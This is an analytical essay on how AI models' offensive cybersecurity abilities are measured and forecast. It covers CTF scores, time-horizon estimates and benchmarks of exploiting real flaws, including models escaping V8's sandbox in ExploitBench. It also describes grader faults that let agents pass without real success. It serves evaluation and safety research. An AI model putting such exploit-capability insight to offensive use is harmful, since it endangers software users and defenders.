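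A test of a model working alone can also miss how much it can help an expert. In December, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) described how Andrew MacPherson, a security engineer, had used GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and other coding agents to find previously unknown vulnerabilities in React, a widely used tool for building websites. His first prompts failed, and he had to guide the model through the work. The case is compatible with OpenAI's decision because the model didn't automate the discovery, but it shows that a model that solved none of Irregular's hard challenges could still help a specialist find real flaws.

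### Did the trajectory continue?

CTF scores couldn't stay on "this trajectory" for long, because a model at 76% has only 24 points left to gain. GPT-5.2-Codex set a new CTF record in December but passed 8 of 11 cyber range scenarios, one fewer than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In February 2026, OpenAI saw "no material change in peak CTF performance" between GPT-5.3-Codex and its predecessor.

Yet GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, less than two months after the December announcement. The biggest change was on the cyber range.

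| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Professional CTF challenges, pass@12 | Record score | The same |
| CVE-Bench, single attempts | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber range, 15 scenarios | 53% | 80% |

The CVE-Bench difference is about three successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be luck. On the range, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8. One of the new passes required the agent to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy and work out how to exploit it. A CTF problem statement would have named the program to examine.

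OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had passed the thresholds on all three tests, so it could no longer rule High out and would apply the safeguards as a precaution. It didn't claim to have shown that the model was High. This follows from the November rule, under which OpenAI had ruled High out for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because that model failed a necessary test.

Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found GPT-5.3-Codex "materially similar" to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, often starting plausibly but failing to adapt when an early assumption proved wrong. OpenAI's range counts one success in 16 attempts as a pass, so a model can do well there and still be unreliable. Irregular described the High classification as a conservative approach to deployment, which is fair because OpenAI based the decision on what it couldn't rule out.

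OpenAI's expectation that its models would soon reach High held up better than the CTF trend it cited. Later models went further, and Astra met the Critical threshold in September. But in February, the first model that OpenAI treated as High scored no higher on CTFs than GPT-5.2-Codex.

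## Turning scores into a growth rate and a forecast

Percentage scores stop at 100, so researchers who want to estimate how fast models are improving, or how capable they will be in a year, need another scale. They have mainly used the odds of success and the length of the tasks a model can complete.

### Odds instead of percentage points

A steadily improving model gains few points while nearly every challenge is too hard for it, many when the typical challenge is near its level, and few again when it has hardly any challenges left to solve. Converting scores to odds corrects for some of this unevenness. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, $p/(1-p)$. GPT-5's score of 27% gives odds of 0.37, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's score of 76% gives odds of 3.17, an increase by a factor of about 8.6.

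The table shows what happens if every step multiplies the odds by that same factor. Only the 27% and 76% are real scores.

| Score | Odds of success | Gain in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 0.04 | |
| 27% | 0.37 | 23 |
| 76% | 3.2 | 49 |
| 96% | 27 | 20 |
| 99.6% | 232 | 3 |

On a chart of percentage scores, these models' progress would seem to speed up and then almost stop. A rise from 96% to 99% hardly shows on such a chart, but it increases the odds of success about fourfold, from 24 to 1 to 99 to 1. OpenAI called GPT-5.5's result on its professional set "saturated", so readers can infer very little from that description about how much better the model was.

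Odds are also hard to compare when scores are near 0% or 100%. On OpenAI's newer set of 63 challenges, a model that solves 61 has odds of 30.5 and a model that solves 62 has odds of 62, so one more solved challenge roughly doubles the odds. If either score is exactly 0% or 100%, the odds can't be compared as a ratio. For example, the best score on the AI Security Institute's expert tier rose from zero to about 70% in a year, which can't be expressed as a finite multiple.

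The multiplier also depends on the scoring rule. OpenAI's 27% and 76% are pass@12 scores, which give a model credit if any of 12 attempts succeeds. If all the challenges were equally hard, which is unrealistic, a pass@12 of 27% would mean a 2.6% success rate on a single attempt, and 76% would mean 11.2%. The odds of success on one attempt would have risen by a factor of 4.8, compared with 8.6 for the pass@12 scores. Both numbers would describe the same improvement, so a multiplier from one test can't be used to predict the multiplier on another.

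### How to calculate a time horizon

A multiplier of 8.6 also doesn't show what the model can now do. Time horizons are easier to interpret because they express ability as a length of human work. The longest first solve time that Zhang and colleagues reported for each model is a crude time horizon, but one lucky solve can raise it a lot. METR's method uses every attempt, including the failures, and has four steps.

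*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR estimated the time people need for 228 software tasks. Typically about four engineers attempted each task, and METR took the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. For the 29% of tasks without usable timings, it used an expert's estimate.

**Fit a curve for each model.** The model attempts every task, usually several times. The evaluator then fits a logistic curve, which assumes that the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line as the logarithm of the task length rises:

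$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person $t$ minutes. The log odds of success are $\alpha$ for a one-minute task and fall by $\beta$ each time the task length doubles.

**Read off the horizon.** The evaluator chooses a success rate $q$, usually 50% or 80%, and solves for the task length at which the curve passes through it:

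$$h_q = 2^{\left(\alpha - \log\frac{q}{1-q}\right)/\beta}$$

At 50% the logarithm in the exponent is zero, so the horizon is simply $2^{\alpha/\beta}$.

The evaluator plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and draws a line through the points. If the points lie near a straight line, the horizon is growing exponentially, and the slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the earlier steps don't use release dates, so the fitted curves don't force the horizons to grow exponentially.

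For a small example, suppose a model makes 20 attempts at each of four task lengths.

| Human time | Successes in 20 | Observed rate | Rate on the fitted curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 minutes | 18 | 90% | 89% |
| 16 minutes | 13 | 65% | 67% |
| 64 minutes | 7 | 35% | 33% |
| 256 minutes | 2 | 10% | 11% |

The best fit has $\alpha \approx 3.54$ and $\beta \approx 0.71$, which means that each doubling of the task length roughly halves the odds of success. The 50% horizon is $2^{3.54/0.71}$, or about 32 minutes. For the 80% horizon, $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$, so

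$$h_{80} = 2^{(3.54 - 1.39)/0.71} \approx 8 \text{ minutes}$$

So the same model has a horizon of half an hour or eight minutes, depending on how reliable it has to be. Suppose a model released nine months later has an 80% horizon of 32 minutes. The 80% horizon has then doubled twice in nine months, or once every 4.5 months.

A model with a 32-minute horizon may finish a task in three minutes, because the horizon is measured in the time people take. The model can't necessarily do everything a person does in 32 minutes. It may fail some tasks that take a person five minutes and complete some that take a day.

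### The AI Security Institute's estimates

The AI Security Institute (AISI) applies this method to its narrow suite of cyber tasks, using the most capable models at each date. It focuses on the 80% horizon and allows 2.5 million tokens per task. Under those conditions, it estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. In February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. A doubling time of $d$ months multiplies the horizon by $2^{12/d}$ each year, which is about 2.8 at the November rate and 5.9 at the February rate. Over two years, the horizon would grow by a factor of 8 at the November rate and about 34 at the February rate.

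The revision doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up between November and February. AISI had even fewer models to fit in its earlier estimates, and the slope of a line fitted to so few points can change considerably when another is added.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then came out well above both trends. In a post that Help Net Security covered in mid-May, AISI said it couldn't tell whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Comparing them with Sonnet 4.5 gives a rough idea of the size of the break. Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to 8 hours takes just under five doublings, which would need about 23 months at the February rate and 39 months at the November rate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared about seven months after Sonnet 4.5 and almost always succeeded on AISI's tasks of eight hours or more. Sonnet 4.5 may have been a little below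 the trend line, and AISI has only six such tasks, but neither caveat is nearly enough to explain a gap of well over a year.

Two other measures support the same conclusion. AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon on software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, from the research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index that doesn't use human completion times. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. Most of those benchmarks test how well a model can build exploits, so the index is a weaker measure of other parts of an attack. Still, the result makes it less likely that the jump came from a quirk of AISI's six long tasks.

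### Peters and Lyptus Research

The first cyber time horizons came from outside government. In July 2025, Peters applied METR's method to five cyber benchmarks in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*. He estimated that the tasks would take an expert between half a second and 25 hours. He found that the horizon was doubling about every 5 months, and that the best models had a 50% success rate on tasks that would take an expert 6 minutes.

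Peters called it a rough research note, and in *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025) he listed its main weaknesses. Each model had attempted each task only once, he had relied heavily on AI assistance to estimate the human times, and all the longer tasks came from CTF contests, which cover only a narrow part of offensive work.

His *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* explains how his later work led to Lyptus Research, a not-for-profit AI safety group in Australia. Lyptus ran a larger study with ten professional security experts and 291 tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the 50% horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Given two million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex reached a horizon of about three hours.

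| Estimate | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peters, July 2025 | 50% | About 5 months | 5.3 times |
| AI Security Institute, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AI Security Institute, February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
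| METR's software tasks, since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

Estimates of the doubling time since 2024 agree fairly well, but the horizons don't. Lyptus's three hours for two models from February 2026 is 30 times Peters's 6 minutes in July 2025. If both figures were on the same scale, the horizon would have doubled every six weeks, far faster than either study found. Most of the difference must come from the tasks, the human times and the number of tokens. Doubling times are therefore easier to compare across studies than horizons, and a line drawn from one study's horizon to another's would give a misleading growth rate.

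### What makes the growth rate uncertain

If every human time in a suite is half what it should be, every horizon will be half what it should be too, but the doubling time will still be correct, because a constant factor cancels when one horizon is divided by another. Errors that grow with task length don't cancel. Suppose the measured horizon rises from 8 minutes to 128 minutes in 20 months, which is four doublings, or one every 5 months. If the short tasks are timed correctly but the long ones would take a typical expert four times as long as recorded, the true rise is from 8 minutes to 512, which is six doublings, or one every 3.3 months.

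First solve times could produce this kind of error because they come from the fastest teams. Peters mainly relied on them to estimate other CTF times, and he later acknowledged that this could help explain why his horizons were so much shorter than METR's. A top team may be only slightly faster than an ordinary professional on an easy puzzle but many times faster on one that most professionals would never finish. If so, first solve times understate professional times most on the hardest puzzles, which makes progress look slower than it is.

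AISI has few human timings for its six longest tasks, so its estimates there could be too long or too short.

A logistic curve can't give a reliable horizon when a model solves nearly every task (saturation), because the estimate depends on the model's failures. If the model in the worked example had succeeded in all 80 attempts, any sufficiently long horizon would fit the results, and the calculation would have no finite answer. If it had failed once, on a 256-minute task, the horizon would depend almost entirely on that failure.

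The best models AISI has tested are close to this point. Even with the 2.5 million token limit, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth too once AISI lifted the limit. The upper ends of their error ranges are therefore very high. AISI can tell that both models beat the trend but not by how much, and an even better model could score about the same on this suite.

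Lyptus also ran its test with a larger token budget, which raised the horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. That is 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at Lyptus's rate of one doubling every 5.7 months. A published horizon can therefore be most of a year behind what an attacker can do by paying for more tokens.

The token limit also affects the growth rate, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. AISI's 4.7-month doubling time applies to a constant token budget. Attackers who spend more each year, or get more tokens for the same money, would see faster growth.

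AISI repeated its February calculation with each model left out in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model was responsible for the result. This check doesn't test for errors that affect all the models, such as a wrong estimate of how long a human needs to complete a long task.

A model's point on the chart can also move after its release date, even if no new model has come out. AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview after its first report, and that version got stronger cyber results than the original.

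**Doublings of the time horizon may not all be equally hard.** Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the log of task length. For tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty for the models hardly rose with length. Outside that range, the relationship was close to the linear one METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

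If AISI's cyber tasks have a similar flat stretch, models' time horizons would double quickly across it and then more slowly, even if their underlying ability improved at a constant rate. Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 16 minutes is in the middle of the range where METR's tasks behave this way. Horizons kept rising well past 30 minutes with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which is some evidence against a slowdown. The flat stretch may also be peculiar to the tasks METR chose, and Nguyen and Fithian studied only software tasks.

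### A forecast that was too slow

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) predicted scores on Cybench and two other benchmarks. Enough time has passed to check the Cybench predictions.

They forecast in two steps. They started with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. They drew a straight line through the ratings of the best models at each date, which gave a predicted rating for future models. Then they ran 17 models on Cybench in a simple scaffold, with at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens per attempt, and fitted an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a score. With $x$ for the release date, $z$ for the rating, $y$ for the score and $\sigma$ for the S-shaped logistic function,

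$$z = cx + d, \qquad y = \sigma(ez + f)$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

$$\log\frac{y}{1-y} = ec\,x + (ed + f)$$

The forecast amounts to assuming that the odds of success grow by a constant factor each month. Its predictions imply that the odds double roughly every five or six months.

Using ratings as an intermediate step made predictions more accurate in tests on 38 earlier models and six other benchmarks. The two-step method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, against 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates. But some of those tests covered predictions only two months ahead, so they were weak evidence about a forecast of a year or more.

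Pimpale and colleagues made a low-elicitation forecast for their own simple scaffold and a high-elicitation forecast that included the best published results.

| Question | Low elicitation | High elicitation | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score in January 2026 | 55% | 66% | Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored at or near 100% on 35 of the 40 challenges |
| Date of reaching 90% | June 2027 | December 2026 | GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 94.0% |

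Models reached 90% at least eight months before the forecast's best guess. GPT-5.5's result is safer to compare with the forecast than Opus 4.6's, because it covers all 40 challenges and averages single attempts. Even so, GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, the first month of the forecast's 95% interval, which ran to April 2029. If Opus 4.6 counts, models reached 90% before the interval began.

The interval was too narrow on the early side because Pimpale and colleagues calculated it by resampling their data 10,000 times and refitting the curves. This method measures how much the forecast depends on the particular models in the sample, but not how the forecast would change if developers found a new way to improve models. Most of the models in the sample had improved through larger training runs, and Pimpale and colleagues warned that models like o1, which use more computation to reason before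 they answer, might make progress faster than the forecast.

Scaffolds probably contributed as well. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the researchers' simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. On Cybench, the two forecasts were only 11 points apart. Pimpale and colleagues attribute the small gap to how little work had gone into improving scaffolds for Cybench. Later scaffolds therefore had room to do better. Contamination may also account for some of the 94%, and a forecast of ability shouldn't be expected to predict that part.

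Progress was faster than the Cybench forecast and both of AISI's trends implied. AISI never offered its trends as predictions, but anyone who had extended them would have expected weaker models in spring 2026. These misses aren't independent evidence that the next forecast will also be too slow, because the same few models from early 2026 account for all of them, and a single burst of progress could have produced them.

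### How long until anyone can run it

Defenders can also use a trend to estimate how much time they have. The developer of a closed model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and cut off a customer. None of these controls works on an open-weight model that an attacker has downloaded. The lag between the best closed models and open-weight models of similar ability is therefore the time defenders have to prepare before anyone with enough computing power can use a capability.

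AISI measured this lag by finding which older closed models performed most like a new open-weight model. On the narrow cyber tasks, the open-weight model did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. On longer attacks in simulated networks, it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI concluded that the open-weight model trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

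If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a model 4 months behind the best one has a horizon about 1.8 times shorter. An open-weight model with that lag might manage 30-minute tasks as reliably as the best closed model manages tasks of just under an hour. The closed model's lead is therefore small, at less than one doubling.

Extending the lag to Mythos Preview is much riskier, because both closed models that AISI used for comparison came out before the jump. A lag of 4 to 7 months from its release in April 2026 would have open-weight models matching it between August and November. If open-weight models instead stay 4 to 7 months behind the old trend, and Mythos Preview is 7 months ahead of that trend, as in Epoch AI's index, open-weight models would need 11 to 14 months to catch up, which means March to June 2027.

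Either range could be wrong. Open-weight developers may work out what produced the jump and catch up quickly, or the jump may have depended on computing power they can't afford. A security team setting a patching deadline should probably use the earlier dates, because finishing a few months too soon does far less harm than finishing too late.

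## From planted flaws to flaws in real software: the tests in between

By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had saturated OpenAI's professional-level CTF challenges. For the model's system card, OpenAI also had it work for days at a time on browsers and other widely used, well-defended software. GPT-5.5 found credible memory errors but never built a complete working exploit. So a model can have a near-perfect CTF score and still fail to exploit the targets that define OpenAI's Critical threshold.

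### The argument from flags to zero-days

Anyone who infers zero-day discovery from CTF scores relies on three premises:

1. The model captures flags by finding and exploiting flaws, not by taking shortcuts.
2. Finding and exploiting a flaw takes the same skills in a puzzle as in real software.
3. The model or its scaffold can supply whatever else real software demands.

The transcripts that Milner and colleagues checked support the first premise for most flags. The other two premises are harder to defend because a CTF challenge leaves out much of the work of a real attack.

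In Sealed Record, the solver knew there was a flaw worth finding, had little code to read, and got a flag as proof of success. Someone examining real archive software has to search far more code, decide what an attacker could gain, and judge whether a suspicious line is really a mistake. Modern software also has protections that make many flaws useless to an attacker.

The lack of a flag matters much more in real software because real software is so large. Suppose a model reviews code one function (a self-contained piece of a program) at a time, recognising 90% of flawed functions and wrongly suspecting 1% of sound ones. In a puzzle with 20 functions, one of them flawed, about 83% of its suspicions are right. In a program with 10,000 functions, again with one flawed, it raises about 100 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of its suspicions are right.

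### Do the skills carry over?

Software can do a lot of this checking. Developers can build a tool called a sanitizer into a test copy of a program, where it stops the program and prints a report if the program misuses memory. An agent that suspects a flaw can write an input to trigger it and run the test copy on that input. A crash then confirms success, as a flag does in a CTF challenge. An evaluator or attacker can also divide a large program among many agents. The agents still have to read unfamiliar code, work out what its author overlooked, and prove it, which are the skills a hard CTF challenge tests.

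Some evidence suggests that these skills carry over to finding new flaws. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could reproduce known flaws in open-source projects. Even the best agents succeeded only about a fifth of the time, but in the process agents triggered 10 previously unknown flaws.

The best evidence on the other side is GPT-5.5's failure on well-defended software. According to OpenAI, the model searched widely enough but lacked judgement about which leads deserved more work, how to turn a crash into something an attacker could control, and which bugs could only crash a program. In a CTF challenge, the author has already made sure that one lead will end at the flag.

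High scores can also reflect narrow training. Wang and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained specifically for software repair, and these reproduced at most 2% of the flaws, although both tasks involve reading large codebases. CTF challenges are convenient for training because a program can grade them, and *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists scores from two projects that trained models on them. A model trained this way might partly learn puzzle authors' habits.

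GPT-5.5's result shows that a high CTF score doesn't guarantee working exploits for hardened software. Models with higher CTF scores may still tend to be better at finding and exploiting real flaws. Four benchmarks help test this, each more realistic than a CTF challenge in a different way.

| Test | What the model gets | What counts as success | What the test leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
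| CVE-Bench, no description | A running web application and a list of possible goals | Achieving any one of the goals | Flaws that are hard to find |
| CyberGym, main task | Source code and a description of the flaw | An input that crashes only the unpatched version | Finding the flaw and building an exploit |
| ExploitBench | Source code and the patch that fixed the flaw | Up to 16 steps towards running the attacker's code | Finding the flaw |
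| FrontierCyber | A real system and an objective | Reaching the objective | Defenders who respond |

### CVE-Bench: real flaws in web applications

Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) built *CVE-Bench* from 40 critical flaws that became public in May and June 2024. For each flaw, they set up a working copy of the application and reproduced an exploit, which took 5 to 24 hours of work. The agent succeeds if it achieves any of eight outcomes, such as reading the database, logging in as the administrator or making the site unresponsive. It isn't told which of these outcomes the flaw allows.

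The benchmark has two configurations, one with a description of the flaw and one without. In 2025 the description made hardly any difference. In the results that *CyberEvolver* compiles, the best success rate on a single attempt was 8% without a description and 7% with one. With five attempts, the rates were 10% without and 12.5% with. A description should have helped more if finding the flaw had been the main obstacle, so these agents probably struggled to exploit a flaw even when they knew roughly what it was. However, differences this small on 40 tasks could be luck.

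Zhu and colleagues also tried the agent design from Cybench. It solved only 2.5% when given a description and five attempts. A team of agents with specialised tools reached 13%.

OpenAI's later models did far better, even without a description or the source code. Single-attempt scores rose from 80% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher still. The company's CTF scores levelled off over the same period, so the two tests show similar trends here.

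Some of the 90% may be spurious, because OpenAI used version 1.0 of the benchmark. *CyberEvolver* describes two faults that a later audit found in the original graders. For one kind of database attack, the grader checked only whether a command appeared in the logs, not whether the database had executed it. This could overstate performance by 32.5%. In another task, the agent was supposed to make the website contact a server but could pass by contacting the server directly. Fixing that lowered success rates by 10%. Version 2.0 corrected both faults.

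If we treat these figures as percentage points and subtract both from GPT-5.3-Codex's score, it is still 47.5%, far above the 2025 results. The faults matter a lot for comparisons with other groups, whose best single-attempt scores in early 2026 were 20.5% and 25%, but less for comparing OpenAI's models with one another, provided all of them took version 1.0.

### CyberGym: known flaws in large projects

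Wang and colleagues built CyberGym from 1,507 known flaws in 188 open-source projects, some with millions of lines of code. The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs programs on random inputs and records which inputs break them.

In the main task, the agent gets the unpatched code and a description of the flaw, including its type and approximate location. It has to write a *proof of concept*, an input that shows the flaw is real. The input has to crash the old version but not the patched one, so an agent can't score by triggering a different bug that the patch didn't fix. Wang and colleagues cite research in which human experts took about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report.

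The benchmark also varies how much the agent knows:

- **Level 0:** only the code, so the agent has to find a flaw by itself.
- **Level 1:** the code and the description, which is the main task.
- **Level 2:** also a record of where the program crashed.
- **Level 3:** also the patch, as when an attacker studies a new fix in order to attack those who haven't installed it.

Comparing a model's results at levels 0 and 1 would show how much of its success depends on someone else finding the flaw first, which no CTF score can measure.

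GPT-5 got the highest score in the 2025 study, 22.0%, but only when it could reason at length before acting. Without that reasoning it scored 7.7%, behind Claude Sonnet 4's 17.9%. These models are now several generations old, so the scores are useful mainly as a baseline. The benchmark's size is a more lasting advantage, because with 1,507 flaws a score of 20% has a margin of error of about 2 points, compared with about 12 for a set of 40.

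CyberGym's main task ends once the agent has made the program crash. Many flaws that crash a program can't be used for anything worse, and an attacker who wants to take control still has most of the work to do. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to defensive work and requires agents to find, prove and patch 920 flaws in 139 projects.

### ExploitBench: from a crash to control of a browser engine

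*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model can get beyond crashing a program. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs a web page's code in Chrome and several other browsers. Google pays $10,000 for the first working exploit of such a flaw, even after it has published the patch. The model gets the patch, so it doesn't have to find the flaw, but it has to overcome V8's normal defences. These include a sandbox, a barrier meant to keep an attacker who exploits a flaw in V8 from reaching the rest of the program's memory.

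Programs check for 16 capabilities, which Lee and Brumley group into five tiers. In the main setting, each model gets three runs of up to 300 turns per flaw and is scored on the best one. The table counts flaws out of 41.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Some control inside the sandbox | Got past the sandbox | Ran its own code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
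| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 18 to 0 in running the attacker's own code, but a test that stopped at the crash would show only a moderate lead of 37 to 27.

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* gives scores of 21 for Mythos Preview and 2 for GPT-5.5, taken from the public leaderboard. Both scores include results from more favourable set-ups. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the 21 combines the main runs with a second set, in which the scaffold prompted the model to keep going or to wrap up. Mythos Preview succeeded on 18 flaws in the first set and 16 in the second, so 13 must appear in both. GPT-5.5 reached the top tier only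 in its developer's own scaffold. Lee and Brumley report one such success, while the leaderboard lists two.

With nudges, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws, up from 13. Gemini's count fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in connection errors. These effects are large, but no set-up brought GPT-5.5 near Mythos Preview at the top tier.

Mythos Preview cost about $204 per run in the main setting, and GPT-5.5 cost about $51. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI could close the gap by spending more on computing power. Lee and Brumley doubt that budget was the obstacle, because the weaker models' runs stalled with widely varying numbers of turns left. More turns would therefore probably help little, but more attempts might help.

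All 41 flaws are public, so the models may have read about them. The grader changes the memory layout between rounds, so a memorised exploit that depends on fixed addresses will fail, but a model can still use techniques it has read about. In one case, Mythos Preview carried out a plan that Lee and another specialist had privately rejected as too complex, which is hard to explain as copying. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, and Lee and Brumley then checked the results.

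Few results are available for newer models. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark scores, lists Claude Fable 5 at 78%, a figure nobody has independently verified. If 78% is the average share of the 16 capabilities, the comparable figure for Mythos Preview is about 62% in the runs with nudges. The 78% can't be the share of cases in which Fable 5 got full control unless the site uses a different measure from Lee and Brumley's.

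Mythos Preview was far ahead at building exploits in two other tests. ExploitGym has 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. With a two-hour limit and some defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 15, according to Cheng and colleagues. Mythos Preview captured another 69 flags without using the intended flaw. Anthropic reports that in a separate test of turning crashes into working exploits, Mythos Preview built eight and Opus 4.8 built two. Anthropic makes all three models and ran them itself.

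### FrontierCyber: real systems with nothing planted

Neither CyberGym's main task nor ExploitBench requires the model to find a flaw. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* does, by giving models an objective on a real system, such as reading the contacts on a phone. The model shows it has succeeded by recovering a secret string that only a successful attack reveals. Some challenges deliberately use old software versions with known flaws, so solving one doesn't always mean finding a zero-day.

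Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular predicts each challenge's difficulty before any model attempts it.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are not very reliable below the Elite band. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular adjusts its difficulty estimates after seeing how models perform, so the overall count is better evidence of Astra's lead than the model's result in any one band.

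An earlier report, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, reported that Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or 10%, against 15% in the newer report. Irregular doesn't explain the change. The 29 added challenges probably don't account for all of it. If the original 197 results had stayed the same, Sol would have had to solve 15 of the 29 new challenges, about five times its earlier success rate.

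A more likely cause is that the test became easier. Irregular warns that even a fixed snapshot can become easier as flaws become public, because a challenge that once required finding a flaw may later require only a known exploit. Better elicitation is another possible cause, but Sol's scores on Irregular's isolated skill tests fell slightly between the two reports, which counts against a general improvement in the set-up.

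Astra solved 2.5 times as many challenges as Sol on the same version, but comparing Astra's 38% with Sol's original 10% would make it seem that the success rate had nearly quadrupled.

Even 38% doesn't mean Astra can break into any well-defended system. Irregular says Astra's successes didn't extend to fully hardened targets. In one challenge, Astra found a flaw in a browser engine and ran its own code there, but Irregular had switched off a sandbox that would normally contain the attack.

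### Did CTF scores predict these results?

They did for CVE-Bench, at least over OpenAI's recent models. They were much less useful for ranking the strongest models on the harder tests.

| Models | CTF result | Result on real flaws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview | 71.4% and 68.6% on AISI's expert tier | Ran their own code on 0 and 18 of 41 ExploitBench flaws |
| Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 | 48.6% and 71.4% on AISI's expert tier | Some control inside the sandbox on 12 and 13 of 41 |
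| Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | Both at or near 100% on 35 Cybench challenges | 15 and 157 of 898 on ExploitGym |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra | 96.7% for Sol, no test for Astra | 34 and 86 of 226 on FrontierCyber |

Epoch AI argues that the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview was hard to see in April because many benchmarks were close to saturated. Saturation explains the Cybench row, where Opus 4.6 had already scored close to the maximum. It can't fully explain the AISI result, because at about 70% there was still room for Mythos Preview to pull ahead. A lead as large as the one on ExploitBench should have shown even on so few tasks. The AISI tasks probably don't require much of what Mythos Preview does best, which is turning a flaw into control of a well-defended program.

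The steps between generations also differ in size. Irregular judged Sol only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5, which had already identified the most severe flaws that Sol found. The next step, from Sol to Astra, was far larger, but OpenAI's CTF test couldn't have shown it because it was saturated.

CTF gains may still give early warning. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that success on the company's hard constructed tasks was near zero until mid-2025 and reached roughly 60% by late that autumn. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved none of the six hard tasks it was given in November, so the rise did not extend to every leading model. In 2026, Sol solved only 10% to 15% of the FrontierCyber challenges, and Astra then solved 38%. Progress on real systems may follow progress on puzzles after a delay, but one such sequence isn't enough to establish how long the delay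 is or whether the pattern will repeat.

### What a proper test would need

Comparing the two kinds of score across many models would be a start, but it could easily mislead. Nearly every AI benchmark score has risen since 2023, so CTF scores would correlate with FrontierCyber scores even if the two tests had nothing in common except that newer models do better on both. A useful test would ask whether CTF scores predict success on real flaws among models with similar general ability:

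$$\log\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = a + b\,\log\frac{x_i}{1-x_i} + c\,g_i + e_i$$

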